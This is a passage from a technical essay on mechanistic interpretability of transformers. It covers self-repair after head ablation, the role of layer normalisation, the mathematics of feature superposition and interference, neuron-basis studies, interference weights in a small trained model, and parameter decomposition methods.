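Some of the repair involves no later component at all. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream vector, particularly if the head agreed with the others about the next token. Layer normalisation then divides by a smaller σ and so amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the effect of ablating a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation as

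change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's contribution

where r is the old σ divided by the new one. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in σ has made up for more than half of the loss.

On the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of the head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. They caution that this is a rough indication, and in places they give the 30% as a share of the repair instead, which is a different quantity. The result also depends on the method of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation factor σ shrank on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, but on 91% when they replaced it with output from other text.

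Normalisation can't account for the best-known case of repair, in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight "backup" heads raise their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. With the normalisation scale σ frozen at its original values, the backups still kept about 80% of their gain in importance. Removing other sets of three heads did not bring out the same backups, though the damage was similar. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly finds that compensation in a vision model depends on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

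### Whether anything is being repaired

A model in use never loses a head, so it is unclear why training would teach it to cope with damage, as the term "self-repair" suggests. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness, but they have no direct evidence for this. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that the repair was purposeful, but after finding the role of normalisation, they warned that many instances might be side effects of putting the model into a state that no real text produces.

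Redundancy could explain some of the rest. If several heads can do the same job, the others may have nothing to do until the first is removed. Rushing and Nanda found support for this when they gave the backup heads the stream vector that the name movers normally read, and the backups started copying names. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of one name mover grew as the model was fine-tuned, perhaps because more heads became backups. But Rushing and Nanda's impression was that induction heads, and the heads that record the previous token, are not repaired.

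Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already active before the ablation. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers gradually moved this signal from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, rather than deleting it. If a component responded only to failure, it would stay inactive until the signal became weak enough. Of 81 later neurons and attention directions, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the compensating direction. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B normally reduced the correct answer's lead by 1.42 on true statements, but increased it by 0.47 once the signal was fully reversed.

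This is good evidence against emergency backups, at least on this task, and it fits the linear response that Patrawala and colleagues found between layers. It doesn't establish Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They chose the later components because those components' outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, and their method avoids most of the normalisation effect. They put that effect's share at no more than 4.5%, but they reversed a signal, which need not shorten the stream vector the way deleting one usually does.

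The closer a component's input weights were to the signal's write direction, the more strongly the component tended to depend on the signal (a rank correlation of 0.73), so the dependence largely follows the virtual weights. In every ordinary run, a component's output depends on what other components wrote, and explaining this doesn't require assuming that the model plans for damage.

### Removing a part and replacing it

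Ablating a component measures how well the model does without it after later components have reacted, which can differ greatly from what the component contributes in normal use. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows this with one of GPT-2 small's name-mover heads. The paper pairs each indirect-object sentence with an altered version in which no name is repeated. Inserting the head's normal output into the altered run raised the score by 2.58, but inserting its altered output into the normal run lowered the score by only 0.29. Both are standard ways to patch a component, but the first makes this head look nearly nine times as important as the second.

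Patching all 144 heads with their output from the altered sentence lowered the score by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are working but push towards the wrong name when the 26 are not.

Substitution, the fourth requirement for an interface, has the same problem. Suppose P adds 1 to a logit and N removes 70% of whatever P writes. A researcher who ablates P sees the logit fall by 0.3 and builds a replacement that adds 0.3. N removes 70% of that too, leaving 0.09. A second researcher matches P's direct contribution of 1 but omits a part of P's output that seems irrelevant to the logit but that N reads. N then removes nothing, and the logit rises by 1 instead of 0.3. A safe replacement has to match everything in P's output that any later component uses, as well as P's effect on σ.

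Replacements that look accurate can therefore do a lot of harm. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries. The model then predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes another experiment in which deleting the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders had failed to reconstruct severely disrupted the model. In both experiments, we can't tell how much of the damage came from side effects and how much from losing useful content that the autoencoder missed. The damage may also depend on the method. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits up a model's weights instead of its activations, and its replacement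 for a different model recovered about 82% of the training compute.

A residual stream does not have to work this way. Tracr is a compiler that turns small programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own orthogonal subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs. In 99 of them, patching a component had the same effect, to within a hundred-thousandth, whatever the rest of the model was doing. The other 30 showed interactions, but these can arise only where an operation combines the patched variable with another that has changed, for example by comparing two counts. A reader could find every such dependence in the program's source code.

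## How features share dimensions, and what it costs to read them

Components outnumber the dimensions of the stream, so their outputs overlap. The features that they write probably outnumber the dimensions too. If features are directions, the stream vector at one position is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

where w_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, f_i is its strength, and m is the number of features. On any one token, most of the strengths are zero. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction has the same form, but here the w's are the directions that the model really uses, which the autoencoder can only estimate.

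A component that reads feature i along w_i takes the dot product of w_i with h. Since w_i · w_i = 1, it gets

w_i · h = f_i + Σ_(j≠i) f_j (w_i · w_j)

The sum is the interference. Another feature contributes to it only if that feature is active and its direction overlaps with w_i. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) points out that layer normalisation doesn't change the ratio of f_i to the interference, because it divides both by the same σ.

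*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* counts overlapping features as superposed only if some decoder can recover each one to a stated accuracy. A decoder here is any procedure that estimates the features' strengths from h. Whether recovery succeeds depends on both the decoder and the feature directions.

### Three features in a plane

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Three features are spaced most evenly at 120 degrees to one another, which makes the dot product of every pair −0.5. The table shows the values read along the three directions, before and after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

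| Strengths written | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two have false readings of −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two are active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5, so the readings show which features are active but not how strong they are. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, its reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

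When two features are active, the stream still contains the information needed to recover their strengths. Only one combination of at most two positive strengths produces each vector in the plane, so a decoder designed for at most two active features could recover both strengths exactly. A dot product followed by a ReLU is too simple to do this. When all three features are active at equal strength, h is zero, as it is when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

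### Why rare features can share a dimension

In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy models that learn arrangements like this one. The models compress a list of made-up features f into fewer dimensions, then compute an approximate reconstruction, ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of learned constants. With five features, two dimensions and many features active at once, the model stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. If the features are sparse, meaning each is active on only a few inputs, the model can store all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

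*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works out in full the case of two features and one dimension, where it is easiest to see why sharing can reduce error. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when present. The model could use the dimension for one feature and always output zero for the other, for an expected squared error of p. Or it could write +1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, and use one ReLU to read the positive part and another to read the negative part. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both ReLUs output zero. The expected error is then 2p², so sharing is better whenever p is below a half. At p = 0.05, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

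The ReLUs are essential here because the best linear reader of that single number explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

We can also calculate how much of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length 1, feature i's share is

share_i = 1 / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. A feature that overlaps with nothing has a share of 1. In a pair of opposite directions each has 1/2, in the 120-degree arrangement 2/3, and in a pentagon 2/5. The shares can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. If GPT-2 small had 50,000 features in its 768 dimensions, the average share would be at most 0.015.

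The neat shapes depend on the details of the toy model. A version with a quadratic output in place of the ReLU can put many features into one large shared block, and correlated features can form clusters or rings. The trade-off between dropping features and tolerating interference carries over to real models. Rare features interfere with one another less often, so dropping them is more likely to do more harm than the occasional misreading.

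### Fifty features in 768 dimensions

A real stream probably has a great many small overlaps. The dot product of two random directions in d dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.036 for GPT-2 small. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference has a standard deviation of

√(50/768) ≈ 0.26

How much this matters depends on how many features are being read. A neuron that checks whether one feature reads above 0.5 would be wrong about 2.5% of the time, which may be good enough. But if the model has 50,000 features, about 1,250 inactive ones would read above 0.5 at each position, compared with about 50 that are active. The expected number of false readings per position would be below one only if at most 11 features were active at once.

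A wider residual stream greatly reduces interference. In DeepSeek-V4's 7,168 dimensions, 50 active features would produce interference of only about 0.08, and false readings above 0.5 would be extremely rare. About 470 active features would bring the interference back to 0.26. All of these feature counts are guesses, since nobody has a complete list of the features in any large language model.

Choosing the directions more cleverly than at random hardly reduces the average interference. According to the Welch bound, a result from 1974, any m directions in d dimensions include at least one pair whose overlap is

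√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

or more, ignoring its sign. For three directions in a plane this is 0.5, so no arrangement beats 120 degrees. For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions it is 0.0358, and random directions already have a typical overlap of 0.0361. The bound comes from a limit on the sum of all squared overlaps, so it applies to the typical pair as well as the worst one. Careful placement could get rid of the few random pairs that overlap by as much as 0.2. But if any 50 features are equally likely to be active together, it would reduce the interference by less than 1%.

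A model can do better by exploiting which features occur together. Overlap between two features does no harm if they are never active at the same time, and a model may even keep groups of mutually exclusive features in separate subspaces. Features that usually occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December" in Vompa's example, can point in similar directions, so that each strengthens the other's reading. But a text about Christmas in July then also produces a reading for "December", so the reading keeps a stable meaning only in the usual contexts.

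### What a single matrix can read

A component can read a feature along a different direction from the one in which the model writes it. The three-dimensional example with two writers did this when it read A's value along a direction at right angles to B. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the writing direction w_i a feature's representation vector and the reading direction b_i its probe vector. Feature j interferes with the reading of feature i by f_j (b_i · w_j), so each probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors. The representation vectors can still be very similar to each other. For instance, they could all include the same large vector, as long as every probe is orthogonal to it. A researcher who compares writing directions might then conclude that two features are entangled when the model can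 separate them easily. This can't happen if all the representation and probe vectors have a length close to 1 and the readings are accurate.

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of probes to read m features, for every combination of up to k active ones. Strengths can range from −1 to 1, and the probes must estimate every feature's strength to within ε, whether or not the feature is active. They proved that a width proportional to k² log m is enough, and that the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k). The lower bound applies when k is at most around log m.

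Having k² log m dimensions is enough because random directions in that space almost certainly overlap by less than ε/k, so k active features together cause an error of less than ε.

The other direction is harder to prove, because it has to cover every possible choice of representation and probe vectors:

1. All the products b_i · w_j form an m × m table. It should have values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 everywhere else, but its rank is at most d, because everything passes through d dimensions.
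2. A table of low rank can't be that close to the identity. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that overlaps by more than ε/k.
3. Counting these pairs shows that at least one probe must overlap this much with at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. An input that activates exactly these k features at full strength shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

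Garg and colleagues also showed that giving each probe a bias and an activation function, such as a ReLU, doesn't significantly increase the number of features a layer can store.

A decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input can work with far fewer dimensions. A classical result in compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, is that a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. The decoder, called basis pursuit, finds the set of strengths that reproduces h exactly and has the smallest total absolute value. Because the strengths must together reproduce h, the decoder can't count the same part of h towards several features. The directions must still be suitable, as random ones usually are. No decoder could recover the strengths of the three features with directions at 120 degrees when all three are active.

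| Decoder | Sufficient width for k active features out of m |
|---|---|
| One linear map, every combination | proportional to k² log m |
| One linear map, random directions and a typical combination | proportional to k log m |
| Sparse optimisation, every combination | proportional to k log(m/k) |

The middle row gives Vompa's result, which limits what we can conclude from the quadratic bound. Garg and colleagues require the probes to work even for the worst combination of k features. Vompa instead fixes any one combination and then draws the directions at random, so the features have no special tendency to interfere. The example with 50 features in 768 dimensions also assumed a fixed combination and random directions.

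The difference is large in practice. For 50,000 features, 5 of them active, with an allowed error of 0.5, a 1% chance of failure and no other noise, Vompa's formula gives a sufficient width of about 645, and the construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 5,250. With 50 active features, the widths are about 6,450 and 525,000. The last figure is more than ten times the number of features, so giving each feature its own dimension would provide such a guarantee with a smaller width.

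Training rewards good predictions on typical text, so Vompa's version is probably closer to what a model needs most of the time. But neither result describes a trained model exactly, since training chooses the directions and real features are correlated. The worst case can also matter when someone chooses the input deliberately. Some researchers suspect that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, exploit interference.

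Transformer components are limited to the simpler kind of decoder, because neurons and heads read the stream through fixed matrices and cannot run basis pursuit in a single step. Vompa cites a proof that several transformer layers can run an iterative version of sparse decoding, so a model could in principle pack features more tightly than any one component can read. The model would have to use layers to unpack them, and whether trained models do this is unknown. Standard sparse autoencoders could miss features stored this way, because their encoders also read in one linear step.

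Of the four requirements, non-interference therefore holds only approximately, and only while few features are active. The frame rule in separation logic lets a programmer ignore the rest of memory regardless of its size, whereas a component that reads one feature from the stream can ignore the others only if most of them are inactive.

### From storing features to computing new ones

A model also needs neurons to compute new features from old ones. A network performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, with each neuron contributing to many of them.

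Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a network has to compute, for every pair of input features, whether both are active. They connect neurons to features at random. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 5%. A neuron adds up the features it reads, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is zero unless at least two of those features are active. Around 25 neurons read both feature i and feature j, and the average of their outputs is used to determine whether both are active. If i, j and four other features are active, the average is about 1.2. If j is inactive but the other five are active, it is about 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 usually separates the two cases, and the same 10,000 neurons can be used for all 499,500 pairs.

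This works only with sparse inputs. If 20 other features are active, the average reaches 1 when i is present and j is not.

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from pairs of features to small circuits. They spread each circuit over many neurons of a larger network and let each neuron serve many circuits. If only a few circuits are active on a given input, each one can average out most of the noise from the others. The construction they first published had a flaw in its output weights, because writing every circuit's result back to the stream separately adds too much noise. Since circuits would share neurons in such a network, a researcher could not divide it into modules by grouping its neurons.

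Computing features requires a wider network than storing them does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a result from Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks with a fixed number of layers and certain families of functions with true-or-false outputs. They proved that such a network of width n can compute at most about n²/log n outputs. Storing N outputs takes a width of only about log N. Ignoring constant factors, a million outputs would take a width of a few thousand to compute but only about 20 to store.

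All of this concerns what networks could do. A well-known example of a trained network that seemed to do it now looks doubtful. In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a toy model with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. A model that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an error of 0.0833 per input, and theirs had a lower error.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to the toy model's residual stream. The model writes its 100 inputs into a 1,000-dimensional stream along fixed random directions. The stream has enough dimensions for all 100 directions to be orthogonal, but random directions overlap slightly, so each input is read back with a little of the others mixed in. The neurons therefore have to correct this mixing as well as compute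 the ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing from the task, the model no longer beat 0.0833. A model trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as training continued without the mixing. Adding more mixing increased the advantage, up to a point. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions where the mixing was strongest.

The "probably" in the title is fair because Bhagat and colleagues have not fully explained how the trained model works. They built a set of weights from the mixing alone, and it beat 0.0833 but did not match the trained model. Their result does not invalidate the mathematical constructions, but it weakens the case that ordinary training finds anything like them.

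### How much real models share dimensions

If interference limits how well a model predicts, its predictions should improve as greater width reduces interference. The average squared overlap between random directions in d dimensions is 1/d, so doubling the width halves the squared interference. Liu and colleagues (2025) used this kind of geometric argument to predict that a toy model's loss falls in proportion to 1/d, and they found a similar relationship in real language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts the empirical connection but considers the mechanism unproven. Wider models usually also have more parameters, which could improve their predictions in other ways.

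Another approach is to count the features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates an effective number of features from how a sparse autoencoder spreads its activity over its dictionary. Any such estimate inherits the autoencoder's errors, such as splitting one feature in two or missing one.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) also casts some doubt on the formula h = Σ f_i w_i itself. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the model's activations. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. If directions simply stood for features, adding more of a direction would give more of the same feature. Hewitt optimised these vectors to produce the effect, so the features that models use on ordinary text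 may follow the formula more closely. Still, a direction that has one effect at one strength may have a different effect at another.

The earliest evidence for superposition came from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. This evidence was never conclusive, because such neurons can also appear when features are orthogonal but don't line up with the neurons, or when training happens to assign two features to one neuron even though there are enough neurons to keep them separate. In 2026, several studies found that neurons are much more orderly than researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

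In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that the field had misread its standard examples. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a vision model seemed to spread a car detector across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. If a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted as separate poles, preliminary checks suggest that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on which activations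 are weak enough to ignore.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons write as well as what triggers them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but their answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is encouraging evidence that meaning is stable across layers, at least along the directions that neurons write.

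Researchers disagree more about how few neurons a model uses at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep for the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

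The group also suspects that using experts makes neurons look more selective than they are. In a model with experts, a router decides which experts process each token, so an expert's neurons receive only a preselected set of tokens. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective.

But splitting a network into experts may also reduce superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) gave toy models 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, either all in one network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, fewer features shared a dimension, but the undivided network represented more features and reconstructed them more accurately. Features in different experts can't interfere inside the hidden layer, but they can in the residual stream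 of a real transformer, because all the experts write to it.

The neuron results don't show that the stream is free of superposition, and they may even suggest the opposite. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each and a stream width of 5,120, which makes 320 neurons for every dimension. If nearly all of these neurons have one clear job, the results of many jobs have to fit into few dimensions. Even if a hundred neurons shared each job, there would be about three times as many jobs as dimensions. The largest Gemma 3 model has a stream width of 5,376, so the 286,000 neurons it needs on a typical token come to about 53 per dimension. The neurons might all be writing combinations of a smaller set of basic features, which would reduce the overlap, but none of these studies shows that they are.

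Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects this kind of compression in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs it far more. Superposition everywhere would also create too much noise, which a model could remove only with error correction that is probably not worthwhile. Linsefors adds that the weight decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons, whereas computation in superposition should produce more. Linsefors argues for this expectation without measuring the stream, but the argument fits the evidence from neurons and the failure of the 50-neuron toy model.

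Clean neurons may give researchers parts whose jobs they can describe, but those parts still have to exchange information through the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even if researchers had a perfect list of features, the model would still write and read them through too few dimensions. Some of the virtual weights between them would then be interference weights, which connect features that have no reason to interact.

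## Connections that exist only because directions overlap

Two features are enough to produce an interference weight. Suppose an earlier layer writes feature 1 along the output vector w₁ = (1, 0) and feature 2 along w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron needs only feature 1, and its input vector is r = (1, 0). Its virtual weights to the two features are

r · w₁ = 1 and r · w₂ = 0.6

The model gains nothing from the 0.6, which is there only because the two directions overlap.

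An interference weight can remain even when it doesn't affect the model's behavior. Suppose the two features never occur together and always have strength 1 when present. The neuron can then subtract 0.6 from its reading and apply a ReLU, so it outputs 0.4 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. The model now behaves as if feature 2 were not connected to the neuron, but the weights still show a connection of 0.6. The barcode generator's code likewise appeared to link encoders that never affect each other in use.

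With only two features, the neuron could avoid the problem by reading at right angles to w₂. Three features in a plane leave no such escape. If their directions are at 120 degrees and each reader uses its own feature's direction, the virtual weights are

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reader 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Reader 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

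Six of the nine weights are interference weights. Choosing different readers would change the interference weights but could not remove them all, because the table has rank at most 2, and a table without interference weights would have rank 3.

If GPT-2 small had 50,000 features, there would be 2.5 billion virtual weights between the features that one layer writes and those that a later layer reads. If the features had random directions of length 1, a typical interference weight would be about 0.036 in size. A useful weight near 1 would stand out, but one of 0.05 would not, because each feature that the later layer reads would have about 8,300 interference weights at least that large.

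### Toy models with a known wiring diagram

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the problem in models simple enough to know which connections should exist. It reuses the toy model that reconstructs its features as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), but examines the product WᵀW, which is a table of virtual weights like the one above. The model should return each feature unchanged, so only the weights on the diagonal are useful. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the diagonal holds 100 of the 10,000 weights.

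Interference can be defined in two ways. The first defines it as the observed weight minus the ideal weight, so a single weight can be partly useful and partly interference. The second removes one weight at a time and measures the change in the model's loss. The weight is useful if the loss rises and interference otherwise. Both methods require too much computation to apply to every virtual weight in a large model.

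Training the model twice from different random starting points gave a way to distinguish useful weights from interference weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. But the interference weights became more structured when the models trained for longer, and in real models a researcher would also have to match the features in one copy to those in the other.

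In this first model, the useful weights were also mostly larger than the rest. Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer language model had found a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as ordinary characters) whose useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap in a second toy model, which had to compute a random sparse set of connections among 128 features using 16 dimensions. They had some trouble finding settings that worked, so their result shows that superposition can cause the overlap, but not how often it does.

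Another of their experiments suggests that some of the largest weights may be the least meaningful. The experiment used two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups were never active together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Training does not penalize overlap between features that are never active together, so two features can have a large weight between them because they are unrelated.

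Olah and colleagues also tried ways to pick out useful weights that take less compute, such as using a weight's size, how often it has any effect, and its average effect. These methods did much better on the share of total benefit they kept than on the number of useful weights they found, because useful weights vary greatly in importance.

### Interference weights in a trained language model

Turner and colleagues looked for the same thing in a transformer trained on real text. Their model has one layer, a residual stream width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact. To describe the MLP layer in terms of features, they trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output logits, turning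 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts a final "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. The example is convincing because it involves only tokens and logits, so the weight can't be the result of a badly chosen set of features.

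To sort the weights, Turner and colleagues gave each one two scores. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that adds to the logit of token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. With w = 2 and s = 1, the effectiveness is 0.18 if the token's probability is 10%, but only 0.0002 if it is 0.01%. A large weight therefore does almost nothing if it promotes a token that other parts of the model have already made very unlikely.

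Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, the rise at one position is

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if token j comes next

and without the final sw if another token does. With w = 2, s = 1 and a probability of 10%, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.91 when token j is the right answer and lowers it by 0.09 when it isn't. The weight is helpful overall if token j comes next more than about 4.5% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of a sample of weights.

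They found both helpful and harmful weights at every size. In a feature for Chinese text, the largest weights connect to fragments of Chinese characters and are very helpful. In a feature for the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights connect to Arabic-script tokens and are useless or harmful. A rule that keeps only large weights would work for the first feature but badly misrepresent the second.

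A large weight can also be unimportant because another path cancels it. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text rather than from tokens. The attention heads supply an almost exactly opposite input for each position, so the sum is nearly constant. The heads also signal that the text is code, both at line breaks and at other white space. Strong negative weights from the other white-space tokens stop the feature from firing on them. The weight from the line-break token is small and does not stand out among the many others.

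A weight's effectiveness is a better guide than its size. The most effective weights from "IN" are those to "T" and then "E", and the weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than these. The most effective weights in the model are overwhelmingly helpful, but effectiveness can't separate helpful from harmful weights in the middle of the range.

Harmful weights are common, but each does little damage. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and about 40% a negative one, though many of these averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The negative values added up to only about 8% of the positive total.

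Even after heavy pruning, this description of the model is still very long. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raises the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raises it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, while the model itself has only 2.9 million parameters. Going by the sample, if researchers knew how much each weight helped, they could keep 90% of the total benefit with 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is not enough, and that the model needs to be described in better units than tokens and transcoder features.

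Researchers can leave an interference weight out of their description of a model, but they can't delete it from the model itself without changing many other virtual weights. In ordinary software, a programmer who finds a function using a variable it shouldn't can remove that line. Both scores depend on the text used to compute them, so a weight that looks irrelevant might still matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues suspect that interference weights matter much less for alignment than useful ones, but they are not fully convinced that researchers can ignore them.

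### Tracing one prompt at a time

Attribution graphs avoid most interference weights by describing what happens on a single prompt. Each node is a feature that is active on the prompt, and each edge shows how strongly one active feature affects another, roughly the virtual weight multiplied by the source's activation. If 50 of 50,000 features are active at each of two layers, only 2,500 of the 2.5 billion virtual weights between them can appear. Interference between two active features remains in the graph. According to Olah and colleagues, avoiding interference weights was the main reason their team at Anthropic began to study attribution graphs.

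However, a graph covers only its own prompt, like a log of one run of a program, whereas an interface specifies what holds on every run. To find everything a feature can affect, a researcher would have to combine graphs from many prompts, and would still miss connections that matter only on rare prompts. Anthropic's team has tried weighting each virtual weight by how often its two features are active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues found that such weightings give results much like effectiveness, so they probably have the same difficulty with the middle range.

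Even for one prompt, an edge is just one number. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that nobody can compute the model's output from an attribution graph alone, because the graph doesn't contain the function that links one node to the next. Gradient-based graphs can also be misleading. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change to its input has almost no effect, so the graph shows a weak edge, even though removing that input might shift the head's attention elsewhere.

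### Splitting up the weights

Virtual weights depend on someone choosing the features first. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's weights into parts, most of which should be unnecessary on any given input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD splits a model's weights into parts that must add up to the original weights. The model should need as few parts as possible on each input, and each part should be simple, meaning it involves few directions and few layers. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the model with only the few parts that contribute most and adjusts them until the output matches the original.

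Sparse autoencoders and transcoders share a common fault: they tend to split one feature into several narrower ones when given a larger dictionary. For example, if a layer only doubles its input, a transcoder can describe it with thousands of entries, each for a slightly different kind of input. APD can't keep adding parts in this way, because its parts must add up to the layer's weights.

In three toy models, APD recovered roughly the mechanisms that Braun and colleagues expected, but it often needed extensive tuning. Each part could also use as much memory as the whole network, which ruled out larger models.

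Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, solved the memory problem with SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

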